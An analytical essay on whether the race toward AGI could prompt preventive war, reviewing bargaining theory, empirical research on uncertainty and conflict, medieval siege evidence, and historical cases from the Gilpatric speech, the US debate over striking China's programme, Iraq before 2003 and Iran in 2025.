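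AGI could create very strong pressure toward war or very little, depending on how quickly states expect it to change the balance of power. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as Import AI explains, a state that is behind may think it still has time to catch up.

How well an attack would work depends on how developers build AGI. If they need a few enormous data centres, destroying those could set a rival back. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres to make such attacks harder. Mazarr thinks an attacker would already have to hit hundreds of targets, and doubts that the attacker's intelligence about its rival's progress would be good enough to justify a war.

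The main danger of attacking to stop AGI is escalation. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might take the gamble if they believed they could stop AGI without starting a general war, which could bring the destruction they hoped to avoid. Leaders would feel the most pressure to attack if they believed their enemies were committed to destroying them. The conflict that leaders might expect, as the paper defines it, includes both armed conflict and excessive demands from a rival that had become stronger. Fearon's argument applies to both the danger of attacking and the expectation of conflict, because nuclear retaliation makes an attack more dangerous for the attacker, and a state with a secure deterrent has less to fear from a stronger rival.

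Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This seems plausible. Before anyone has AGI, a leader would be risking war over a forecast. A government that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose, and might be able to use it to attack more effectively. But by Fearon's reasoning, that government still could not safely bomb a nuclear-armed competitor.

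Suppose a leader sees a 5 percent chance that a rival's AI will neutralize their country's nuclear deterrent, and considers this as bad as nuclear war. Suppose also that an attack would have a 50 percent chance of removing the danger. Attacking would then reduce the risk of disaster only if it had less than about a 2.5 percent chance of causing a nuclear war. It is hard to imagine a leader being that confident that bombing data centres across the United States or China would not lead to one, though covert sabotage might seem safe enough.

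### If leaders do not share Fearon's view

Leaders will base such calculations on the probabilities they believe, which may be badly wrong. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the editors point out that fear of an AI-enabled disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike were impossible. Mueller, who distinguishes most sharply between strategic reality and perception, lists four powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to bring: unstoppable military and cyber attacks, invulnerability to nuclear attack, explosive growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. A leader who believed in the first two would have little reason to trust a nuclear deterrent.

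Mueller argues that the AI race would cause more wars only if it made leaders more interested in using force and if deterrence also failed. He is somewhat reassured that wars between states have been rare, especially in the past 80 years, and that leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks. But he attributes major wars largely to bad decisions by clever leaders who had fairly good information. Japan began a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders were desperate about the alternative, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively.

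In *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND paper, Mueller writes that not knowing what AGI will do might make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger remains unclear.

Others think the fear of losing would overwhelm this caution. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, predicts that states at risk of losing their nuclear deterrent would adopt high-risk strategies to preserve it. It also says that many leaders expect AGI to be militarily decisive, citing Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely if they see the alternative as certain defeat and loss of sovereignty.

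A small chance of losing the deterrent does not by itself justify war, however, because war could also end in nuclear destruction. In the calculation above, a leader who put that chance at 5 percent would still reject any attack with a 3 percent chance of causing nuclear war. Fear of losing the deterrent is a better reason for sabotage and a rapid nuclear build-up, both of which could start a crisis. Mueller thinks some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, but nobody can be sure in advance which ones. A state that expects to keep its role secret is also hard to deter with threats of retaliation.

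Fearon's argument relies more or less heavily on shared beliefs depending on which state is mistaken. A weaker state that doubts its deterrent can add submarines, decoys and better-protected communications without its rival's agreement or trust. Its fear is dangerous mainly if AI seems to be improving faster than the state can build these things. Fearon thinks a shorter path to advanced AI could be more destabilising because governments might panic.

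A stronger state's overconfidence is harder for others to correct. In the auction example, if A wrongly believed that its defences would prevent four-fifths of the damage from a nuclear war, it would run a risk of almost 5 percent instead of backing down at 1 percent. B would still run a risk of 3 percent, so both might stand firm for longer. Fearon doubts that a leader would plan a first strike that relied on an untested system. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

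Weisiger expects preventive war over AGI to be unlikely to the extent that policymakers accept his view of its limits. He thinks military AI will be destabilising only if they believe stronger claims about AI. The exercises that Predd and colleagues describe support his concern about policymakers' beliefs.

Mueller therefore advises a state that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He concedes that the American government has little influence over such claims compared with companies that want to attract investment. Jack Clark, who writes Import AI and co-founded Anthropic, sees a dilemma for anyone advising governments, because keeping leaders ignorant of powerful AI seems crazy, but convincing them of its power may make an attack more likely.

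Disclosure could help if it addressed a rival's fear that its forces would not survive a first strike. A demonstration of a new model shows the rival that it is behind, but not whether its submarines are still safe. The leading state could say that they are, but a state preparing a first strike would say the same. The rival would have better reason to believe its own engineers than this assurance, if they had used the best AI they could get to try to find its submarines and break into its command network.

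## Whether uncertainty about relative power predicts war

Giving a rival information about relative strength, such as reassurance about its submarines, prevents wars only if uncertainty about strength helps to cause them. Bargaining models show how it could, and political scientists have tested whether it does using records of disputes between states, medieval sieges and laboratory games.

### Why hidden strength is hard to measure

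To test the information problem, a researcher needs to know when a government had private information about its strength. But if the information was visible enough to enter a dataset, the rival could probably see it too. Most studies therefore use a proxy, something observable that should rise and fall with uncertainty.

Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that the difficulty is more fundamental, because the cause of war lies in the part of an outcome that a statistical model leaves unexplained, called the error term. Governments take whatever they both know into account when they negotiate a deal, so shared knowledge cannot explain why the deal failed. Whatever they do not know cannot guide their decisions. War therefore results from mistakes, when one side underestimates the least that the other will accept. Rational governments would correct any pattern they noticed in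 their mistakes, so the mistakes that remain are random. Share prices are similar, because they already reflect what traders know and move only in response to unexpected news.

Gartzke concluded that researchers could learn to identify states that might fight, but that predicting which of them would do so was little better than tossing a coin. In one example, two states, A and B, divide $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost A $20 and B anywhere from zero to, say, $50, but A does not know B's exact cost. A demands $75, which a B with average costs would just accept, so the half of possible Bs with below-average costs fight.

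A does better if it demands $65, which only a B with costs below $15 refuses. The chance of war falls to 30 percent, and A's average payoff rises from $52.50 to $54.50. If A knew that B's costs were at most $20, it would do best to demand $50, and there would be no war. Someone who knows how uncertain A is can therefore predict how often war will break out, though not which B will fight.

Gartzke also saw ways to test the theory. Researchers could compare pairs of states that differ in how uncertain they are about each other, or use facts that one side did not know at the time but that came out later. Case studies are less useful. If uncertainty only sometimes leads to war, then for each uncertain crisis that ended in war there should be others, just as uncertain, that ended peacefully, and a historian who studies only the wars will miss them.

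Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa point out that states choose how much to learn about their own strength, and may try hardest to learn when they are already thinking of fighting. A correlation between ignorance and war in a large sample may therefore partly reflect that choice.

### Equal power as a proxy

Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, used equality of power as a proxy for uncertainty. This might work because the same error in estimating a rival's forces changes a state's chance of winning more when the two sides are equal. Suppose that chance equals the state's share of the two sides' combined forces. If the state believes the two are equal but the rival's forces are really 20 percent larger, its chance is about 45 percent instead of 50. If it believes it has nine times the rival's forces and makes the same mistake, its chance is about 88 percent instead of 90.

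Reed combined a bargaining model with data on past conflicts and found that militarised conflict was more likely as two states approached equality. This finding is consistent with both the information problem and the commitment problem. States often become equal because one is overtaking the other, and power transition theory, one of the two older theories Reed evaluated, holds that wars happen at such moments. Evidence of equality alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the two governments misjudged each other or one of them feared a further shift in power.

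It is also unclear whether governments find equal rivals harder to judge. In *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, Irajpanah (2023) used software to analyse the language of 188 National Intelligence Estimates, the formal joint assessments of the American intelligence agencies. Analysts expressed at least as much uncertainty about evenly matched adversaries as about unequal ones, which gives Reed's proxy some support. But Irajpanah reads the informational theories as predicting that unequal rivals create more uncertainty, so theorists disagree about whether parity should raise or lower it. The analysts also found equal adversaries more threatening, and it may be hard to separate uncertainty from alarm in what they wrote.

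Most studies use a weak measure of power, an index that combines a state's military spending, troops, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the ratio of two states' scores predicted who would win a dispute, and found it barely better than guessing. They then used machine learning to build a measure from the same data, and it predicted outcomes about ten times better.

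They also used the new measure to rerun a later study by Reed and colleagues, and found that conflict was most likely when the state with less of the disputed benefits had much more of the power. A mismatch between what a state has and what it could take may therefore matter more than whether the two states are equally powerful. The results also imply that two states with equal scores in the 2003 study may have been far from equal on the battlefield.

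Kaplow and Gartzke (2021), in *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, attribute part of the problem to a gap in theory. Scholars widely treat uncertainty about military power as a cause of war, but have said little about where it comes from or when it should be high. This leaves no good way for researchers to choose a proxy for uncertainty, or for governments to tell which rivals are most likely to misjudge them.

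### When uncertainty makes states cautious

Another line of research finds that uncertainty is associated with peace. In *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, Bas and Schub (2016) studied how hard it is to predict who would win a war that other states might join. No outsider can stop a state from winning if it is far stronger than all the others, but if several states are about equally strong, any of them could decide the result. Bas and Schub expected governments to be more careful in the second case. Their measure of uncertainty counts all the states relevant to a possible conflict and gives more weight to the stronger ones.

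Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) compares a very predictable international system with a very unpredictable one, at the 10th and 90th percentiles of the uncertainty measure. As uncertainty rose, the probability of conflict fell from 15.6 to 9.7 percent, and the expected number of new conflicts a year fell from around 11 to less than one. The researchers allowed for other influences, including distance, type of government, rivalry and existing alliances. When they counted only states in the same region, neighbours and major powers, the expected number of conflicts fell to about a quarter, but the effect on the probability of conflict was not always statistically significant.

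The two main figures are hard to reconcile, since one implies that the risk fell by more than a third and the other that conflicts almost disappeared. The lower estimate is safer to rely on, because the higher one comes from yearly totals, which provide only one observation a year, and much besides uncertainty changed over the period. The data also cover all militarised disputes, including threats and shows of force as well as wars.

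The same two researchers found the opposite effect when they studied secret alliances, of which they identified 36 between 1815 and 1956. A state with a secret ally is stronger than its opponent knows, and because historians have since discovered these pacts, researchers can now identify which states had this hidden strength. Conflict was more likely when a state had it.

Thirty-six pacts is a small sample, and governments do not sign pacts at random. A government that expects to fight soon has more reason to look for an ally, so the pact may be a sign of coming war rather than its cause. Governments can also choose to reveal a secret pact. Lindsey (2015) recounts in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that in 1887 Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador Germany's secret treaty with Austria to get better terms. Lindsey argues that states have often found ways to prove their strength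 without sacrificing much. If so, the alliances that stayed secret may be mainly those whose members preferred surprise to deterrence.

Secret alliances can be used to test whether a gap in knowledge leads to conflict, which is the question that matters for disclosure. Even a solid link between secret alliances and conflict would not prove that mutual optimism was the cause, because Fey and Ramsay's objections to that explanation hold even if leaders learn imperfectly from what they see.

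### Why the two results can both be true

The first finding is about uncertainty when both governments have the same information about the odds, and the second is about uncertainty when one government knows more than the other.

Suppose A and B have equal chances of winning a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. If they care only about the average outcome, war is worth 0.4 to each, so both would accept any peaceful deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose instead that both dislike risk, and value a coin toss for the whole prize no more than a sure 0.4. War is then worth only 0.3 to each, and the bargaining range widens to between 0.3 and 0.7. If one side were nearly certain to win, war would carry little risk, so their dislike of risk would barely widen the range.

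Now suppose A has a secret ally that raises its chance of winning to 95 percent. War now carries little risk for A, so it expects close to 0.85 from fighting. B still believes the odds are even and will not take less than 0.3. Together they demand about 1.15, so no deal satisfies both. If B learned of the ally, it would expect to lose and would settle for very little.

Uncertainty that both sides share makes war less attractive only if they dislike risk. In Gibilisco and colleagues' model, governments care only about average outcomes, so shared uncertainty about the odds doesn't make them more cautious. If Bas and Schub are right about caution, real governments have a reason to keep the peace that those in the model lack. Disclosure could weaken that reason, because proof that one side would almost certainly win closes any gap in knowledge but also removes the stronger side's fear of losing.

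### Certainty without good grounds

Both kinds of study assume that leaders' confidence reflects what they know. Schub tested this in *Are You Certain?* by measuring how certain American leaders and advisers sounded in more than 850 declassified texts from 44 Cold War crises. When officials' certainty about an opponent's military matched the available information, it was associated with peace, as bargaining theory predicts. But when they thought their information was more precise than it was, greater certainty could make war more likely.

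Schub found this error most common when the people in charge of diplomacy did not help make the estimates, and when leaders had no combat experience. All the documents come from one government, so they don't show what its opponents believed, and a researcher has to judge whether an estimate was better founded than it looked. Still, this is one of the few tests that measure what decision-makers thought instead of inferring it from the balance of power.

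Overconfidence is common among the people who advise governments. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 national security officials, found that they shared biases widespread in the general public, despite having strong reasons to judge uncertainty accurately. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Training officials is much easier than inspecting a rival's data centres, and it might also do more good if states disagree about relative power because of how officials judge evidence rather than because they lack it. However, the study measured officials' judgments and did not examine decisions about war.

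### Cannon in the fifteenth century

New weapons are a closer precedent for AI than alliances or the number of great powers. In *Learning When to Fight*, a study of medieval sieges that shares its title with Gibilisco and colleagues' model, Tchaouchev (2025) argues that new weapons spread faster than knowledge of how to use them. Each government runs its own tests and makes its own plans for a weapon, and its officers may exaggerate or understate the weapon's value to protect their budgets. Two governments can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same technology. Once they have seen it in battle, their estimates should move closer together, and they should find it easier to agree without fighting.

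By the early 1440s, the best European cannon could break castle walls, but many commanders did not believe it. A survey of fifteenth-century military manuals found only one from before the 1450s that mentioned cannon. That manual's author, Christine de Pizan, thought capturing a well-defended castle or city would take 248 cannon, roughly as many as the kingdom of France had in the 1450s.

In 1453 an Ottoman army used up to 70 cannon to take Constantinople, whose land walls no besieger had breached in a thousand years. The Ottoman guns were no more advanced than western ones, but the army used them in a new way. It fired several guns together at one point and had brought enough ammunition to keep firing, so the defenders could not repair the damage in time. Someone who had inspected the guns beforehand would have learned little about the army's strength.

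Detailed news of the siege spread slowly, and Greek refugees did not reach England until 1455. Tchaouchev used the delay as a natural experiment. If the news led defenders to surrender rather than withstand a siege, sieges should have become rarer first in the places that heard it first. Tchaouchev collected records of 357 sieges in western and central Europe between 1443 and 1463, assigned each to a Catholic diocese, and estimated the cost of traveling there from Constantinople. The study compared how the number of sieges changed after 1453 in nearer and more distant dioceses.

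Dioceses whose travel costs to Constantinople were lower by one standard deviation, a typical difference, had about one fewer siege each in the decade after the city fell. In the first five years, their yearly rate of sieges was 94 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and over all ten years it was 80 percent lower. The difference should have shrunk if learning caused it, because the news eventually reached everyone.

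Several details make the size of the effect doubtful. The 94 percent reduction comes from comparing dioceses within the same state, adjusting for towns, castles and trade routes. A simpler comparison across Europe gives a reduction of about half. When that simpler comparison uses straight-line distance instead of travel costs, it shows no reduction in the first five years, though a comparison within states still does. The ten-year estimate is only marginally significant. Nearer and more distant places may also have begun to diverge before 1453, which would mean that something other than the news contributed to the difference.

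The study also tests only half of the theory. It shows that sieges became rarer after a demonstration of cannon, but not that doubts about cannon had made them more common. The yearly number of sieges was roughly constant before 1453.

Tchaouchev's explanation holds up against some rival ones. Removing France and Britain from the data, to allow for the end of the Hundred Years' War, does not change the conclusion. The number of wars also did not fall near the Ottoman Empire, where states might have stopped fighting each other to unite against it. Three successive popes and the Holy Roman Emperor, Frederick III, tried to organise a crusade, but other rulers kept quarrelling.

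Wars did not become rarer, which also limits what we can conclude from the result. A town that expected cannon to destroy its walls could surrender, or it could send its forces out to fight in the open, where slow and inaccurate guns were less useful. The news about cannon prevented sieges whose outcome had become obvious, but some of the fighting probably moved to places where the outcome was still in doubt.

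Not every successful use of the weapon changed people's minds. France used improved artillery to reconquer Normandy and Gascony from the English between 1449 and 1453. Tchaouchev found no sign that sieges became rarer near either region afterwards, and weak evidence that they became more common near Gascony. The French victories could also have come from France's new alliance with Burgundy and its larger army, and the English had captured some of the same towns thirty years earlier by older methods. The fall of Constantinople was a better demonstration because it was hard to explain any other way.

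Tchaouchev found fewer sieges once everyone knew that cannon could break walls. Offence-defence theory predicts more, because it holds that war is more likely when attacking is easier than defending. But an advantage for the attacker need not cause fighting if the defender recognises it and makes concessions. Tchaouchev's result also seems inconsistent with Bas and Schub's finding that conflict is more likely when victory is certain. This may be partly because the studies counted different things. Bas and Schub counted militarised disputes, which include cases where a weak state gives in to a threat, whereas a town that opens its gates does not appear in Tchaouchev's count of sieges.

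### Evidence for the commitment problem

Hidden strength may have been hard to link to war because commitment problems cause more wars. Gartzke thought this unlikely. Suppose a declining state attacks because its rival cannot credibly promise restraint. If the war ends in a settlement that both states can trust, Gartzke argued, they could have agreed to it beforehand and avoided the losses. If no such settlement exists, they must fight until one can no longer continue, and the prospect of such a terrible war should deter both. Gartzke concluded that preventive wars should be rare and intense, but presented this as an assertion because nobody knows what share of wars is preventive.

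One reply is that if the declining state goes to war and destroys the industry behind its rival's growth, it no longer has to trust any promise about how the rival will use that growth. The rival may refuse to dismantle the industry by agreement, because it would then have to trust the declining state not to exploit its weakness. Gartzke also suggested that a rising state could compensate the declining state in advance, but by Powell's condition this fails when the expected shift in power is larger than everything the rising state can hand over.

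Laboratory experiments avoid the measurement problem because the experimenter decides who knows what. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), Kai Quek had participants bargain for money with and without private information, and with and without an expected shift in power. The expected shift, which creates a commitment problem, sharply increased the frequency of conflict. When a shift was expected, adding private information made no significant difference to that frequency.

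In the earlier two-day example, the rival knows that the leader's advantage is growing and attacks because no offer is large enough, whatever else the leader may be hiding. The experiment suggests that people behave similarly. If so, a government whose lead is visibly growing would gain little by disclosing the exact strength of its forces. But the participants stood to lose only a few dollars, far less than states lose in a war, and a result that is not statistically significant does not prove that private information has no effect.

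Outside the laboratory, researchers have to estimate what governments expected. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) estimated the shifts in power that states could expect, rather than using the shifts that followed, because a state attacks over a decline it foresees. They found that war was more likely when a state could expect a larger shift in its rival's favour. This is more direct evidence for the commitment problem as a cause of war than Reed's study is for the information problem, because Bell and Johnson measured something closer to the supposed cause.

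It still relies on the researchers' own forecast, and a government may have expected something quite different, as German leaders did if they overestimated how quickly Russia would grow after 1914. Forecasts based on industry and population also share the weakness that Carroll and Kenkel found in the standard index. If those figures barely predict who will win a dispute in the same year, they are an unreliable guide to who would have won one ten years later.

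In *Uncertainty and International Conflict*, Alam proposes to estimate both causes together. Records show whether a conflict began, but not which cause was responsible. The method treats the two causes as separate hidden processes that may be related, and uses different variables to predict each. This could show whether their relative importance differs between wars. The results will depend on which variables researchers assign to each cause, and a variable such as equality of power could plausibly predict both.

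### What carries over to AI

No number from these studies can be applied directly to AI. The standard index includes steel and soldiers but not software, chips or skilled researchers, so two states could have equal scores while one was far ahead in military AI. A new index of AI strength would have to meet Carroll and Kenkel's test of whether it predicts who prevails in disputes. Nobody can carry out that test until states have had many disputes in which AI mattered. Until then, similar AI capabilities in two states are not evidence that those states are more likely to fight.

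The effect of secret alliances is more relevant, because it depends on a gap in knowledge and not on any particular weapon. If a government's military AI is much better than its rival thinks, its position is similar to that of a state with a secret ally. But a government that learned of a secret alliance could judge roughly how much strength it added, because armies were familiar, while a rival that learned of a secret AI system might still not know how useful it would be in battle.

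Bas and Schub's finding about caution is harder to apply to AI. In their account, governments hold back largely because other powerful states might join the war. This source of caution would be weaker if military AI were concentrated in two countries, because few outsiders could reverse the result, and stronger if several states had comparable AI. A state that expects its AI to predict how third parties would react might also become less cautious, even if the predictions are wrong.

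The cannon study suggests that seeing a new weapon used skilfully might change a rival's mind more than inspecting it would. Commanders across Europe had been able to buy or inspect good guns for years and still disagreed about them. They changed their views in 1453, when an army used the guns skilfully against the strongest walls they knew. A test score or a demonstration of a new AI model is more like an inspection of the gun, because it does not show how well the armed forces could use the model. A rival can also explain away an unimpressive success, as Europeans seem to have done with the French campaigns. A joint exercise or a realistic trial that the rival's own officers watched would be closer to what happened in 1453, but it would also show them how to copy the method.

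Even a convincing demonstration would probably prevent only some kinds of conflict. A weaker state that knew AI could break into a command network might concede a dispute whose outcome depended on that network, or it might prepare to fight in a way that made the network less important. The medieval evidence gives no reason to expect fewer wars overall.

The laboratory evidence is the least realistic, but it addresses the situation AI is most likely to create, in which strength is hidden and changing fast. If Quek's result holds for governments, disclosing current strength would do little good where everyone already expects a large shift in power. However, Quek's participants knew that power would shift, while governments disagree about whether AI will shift it at all. An experiment in which one side could reveal whether its power was growing would test the case that matters most for disclosure.

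Finally, most of the historical record comes from states that could not destroy each other within hours. All the secret alliances in the sample date from 1956 or earlier, when nuclear arsenals were new, and the sieges are five centuries older. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the same gap in knowledge would be less likely to start a war between the United States and China than between two of their neighbours that have no nuclear weapons.

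## What happened when states revealed or hid their strength

In October 1961 the American government publicly told the Soviet Union that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and knew it. Few governments have revealed their relative strength so plainly to another nuclear power. In three later cases, a state was trying to build nuclear weapons or others suspected that it was: China in 1963 and 1964, Iraq before 2003, and Iran in 2025.

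### The Gilpatric speech

In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief with boasts, though he knew he had only a handful of such missiles. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (Digital Commonwealth, 1986), Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, explained that the American estimates had relied on the Soviets' goals and plans, not on the forces they had built.

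Soon after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he had found no missile gap, which embarrassed the White House. By September 1961 satellite photographs had convinced American intelligence that the Soviets had very few long-range missiles. The two countries were then in a crisis over Berlin. Khrushchev had threatened that by the end of the year he would sign a treaty with East Germany ending Western rights of access to the city.

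On 21 October Gilpatric told a meeting of business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. Time's *Our Real Strength* described the speech as the administration's sternest warning yet to Russia, and noted that Kennedy and the State Department had approved it. American officials also gave detailed briefings to their NATO allies, knowing that Soviet agents had penetrated some of those governments. Khrushchev had more reason to believe reports from his own spies than a public speech, which he could dismiss as boasting.

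What Khrushchev learned was that Washington also knew how few missiles he had, so he could no longer win better terms by seeming strong.

It is less clear that the speech calmed the Berlin crisis. Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, and the Berlin Wall had already stopped the flight of East Germans that had made Berlin urgent for him. Less than a week after the speech, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie. The tanks withdrew after a day, and Khrushchev never carried out his threat. But in September 1962 he was again pressing American visitors about Berlin.

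By then Soviet missiles were on their way to Cuba, and historians disagree about how much the speech contributed to the decision to send them. The Soviets had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba, so sending them there was a quick way to make up for the shortage that Gilpatric had exposed. But Khrushchev also had reason to fear for Cuba, because the United States had sponsored a failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. He gave both reasons in his memoirs. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had predicted the missiles in at least a dozen reports. His list of their purposes, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume XI*, begins with what they would provide to Cuba. In an interview held by the broadcaster WGBH, Gilpatric called the missiles an important tactical step that would complicate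 American policy on NATO and Berlin, rather than a major strategic move.

Gilpatric's speech probably contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba, but was probably not necessary for it. Khrushchev decided in the spring of 1962, more than six months after the speech, and would have known he was behind even if Gilpatric had said nothing. The speech left him less to gain from bluffing, and so more to gain from acquiring real strength quickly. It also concerned how the balance was changing. Gilpatric told WGBH that American superiority was "a dynamic condition", not a static one. The Soviets could not attack to stop the American lead from growing without bringing about their own destruction, so they looked for a faster way to catch up and secretly sent missiles to Cuba. Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the missiles before he settled on a naval blockade.

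### The American debate about attacking China

American officials knew by 1959 that China had a nuclear weapons programme, and intelligence agencies expected a first test in 1963 or 1964, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). In a 1960 estimate, intelligence analysts warned that China's leaders might misjudge risks, and that having the bomb would make such misjudgments more dangerous. Many policymakers thought a war with China was inevitable.

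Kennedy and his advisers considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear facilities. They discussed bombing and covert raids, and raised preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, noted talk of an "accidental drop" in his diary after a White House meeting on 21 June 1963. The State Department's published record of the meeting omits the passage, according to the Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

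In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Some historians conclude that Kennedy was considering a joint military strike if political efforts failed. Others think that he had no specific plan and was not pressing for one.

The debate continued under Lyndon Johnson. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff studied options that included nuclear weapons, and the CIA planned covert action against the test site at Lop Nor. American officials also approached the Soviets about working together but found them uninterested, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. In September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather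 let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one on 16 October.

American officials could see that China was growing stronger, but their information was incomplete. In August 1964, American intelligence thought China's first nuclear test would probably not come until after the end of the year, but it came in October. Officials were also not sure they knew of every important site, so an attack might have started a war and only delayed the bomb.

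The Diplomat credits the State Department study with preventing a nuclear war, but the United States had other reasons not to attack. Soviet help was not available, an attack risked a war with the world's most populous country, and Johnson faced an election in November. The bomb was also likely to give China less than the most alarmed officials feared. According to the National Security Archive, a major State Department study of October 1963 concluded that the bomb's "direct military value" lay in deterring attacks on Chinese territory. In Powell's terms, the shift in power was small compared with the losses from a war, because the United States was not trying to take Chinese territory and would remain far stronger in nuclear weapons for many years.

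Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, give the most detailed account of these discussions. Their documents show that the idea had serious supporters, but can't show how close either president came to ordering an attack, since governments plan many attacks they never carry out.

China did almost nothing to reassure the United States before its first nuclear test in 1964. On the day of the test, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but no one could enforce that promise.

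### Iraq before 2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection, with sanctions to stay in place until it did. Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons that summer and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards, according to the Belfer Center's seminar announcement *Cheater's Dilemma*. Because no inspectors watched the destruction, Iraq also lost the best evidence that it had disarmed.

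The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), explains why Iraq struggled to convince other governments that it had no hidden weapons. Revealing more about its past programmes gave those governments new grounds for keeping the sanctions, but continuing to deny the programmes kept the sanctions in place too. Saddam Hussein also struggled to control the officials who dealt with the inspectors. He ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but they kept behaving as if they had something to hide. Foreign governments reasonably took this as evidence of hidden weapons, though it was partly because the officials were not following orders.

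Saddam had other reasons to be evasive. Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 settlement many times, and the United States had responded only with occasional air strikes. He also worried about looking weak to Iran, and proof that would have reassured the United States might have encouraged the Iranians.

UN weapons inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away. By March 2003 they had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and they asked for more time. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

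A clean inspection report does little to reassure a government that expects inspectors to miss things. Suppose a government thinks it 80 percent likely that Iraq has hidden weapons, and believes that inspectors would find them half the time if they existed. After the inspectors find nothing, it should still put the chance at 67 percent. If it believed the inspectors would find them 90 percent of the time, its estimate should fall to 29 percent. Giving the inspectors more time would have helped by making them more likely to find any weapons, but only if the government was willing to change its mind.

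Inspections can also help when they find nothing. According to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, inspectors usually watch the places where a state could build weapons most cheaply. A state that wants to cheat must then build them somewhere more expensive, which makes its promise not to build weapons easier to believe.

Scholars disagree about whether better evidence would have prevented the Iraq War. Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States invaded mainly to stop a suspected nuclear programme, which it thought would cause a large and rapid shift in power, and that a rational government could have made that choice given what it knew. David Lake's *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* finds the information and commitment problems central to the war, but Debs and Monteiro report that Lake also thinks explaining it requires more attention to how leaders actually behave.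 If leaders misread evidence, giving them more of it may not change their decision.

Historians also disagree about the motives for the Iraq War. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into a security school, which stresses fears about Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which holds that the purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance. Proof of disarmament could have removed the main reason for war only if the security school is right. If the hegemony school is right, proof would have deprived the Bush administration of its best public argument. That might have made the war harder to start, but the motive would have remained.

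### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Inspectors knew far more about Iran's nuclear material in June 2025 than they had about Iraq's programmes. Iran had accepted limits and close monitoring under a 2015 agreement, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran abandoned its commitments in steps from May 2019. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, continued to measure Iran's enriched uranium. In May 2025 it reported 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. This was almost 50 percent more than three months earlier, an increase that was publicly reported at the time (PBS News, *Iran increases stock of near weapons-grade uranium, UN nuclear agency says*).

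Inspectors knew less about other parts of Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had removed the agency's monitoring equipment in 2022, so they no longer knew how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, it had made. On 9 June 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that he could not determine whether nuclear material from three undeclared sites was still outside inspection (IAEA, 2025). Iran replied that its 60 percent uranium was fully under IAEA monitoring. Both statements could be true, because accurate measurements at known sites do not rule out the existence of unknown ones.

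IAEA inspectors visited the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. On 12 June the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran wrote to the agency that it planned to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and install more advanced centrifuges at Fordow. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that inspectors arranged to visit the new plant on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning before the visit could take place. Iran's letters announced plans to expand enrichment to a rival that was about to strike, but they can hardly have caused the attack, which Israel must have prepared long before.

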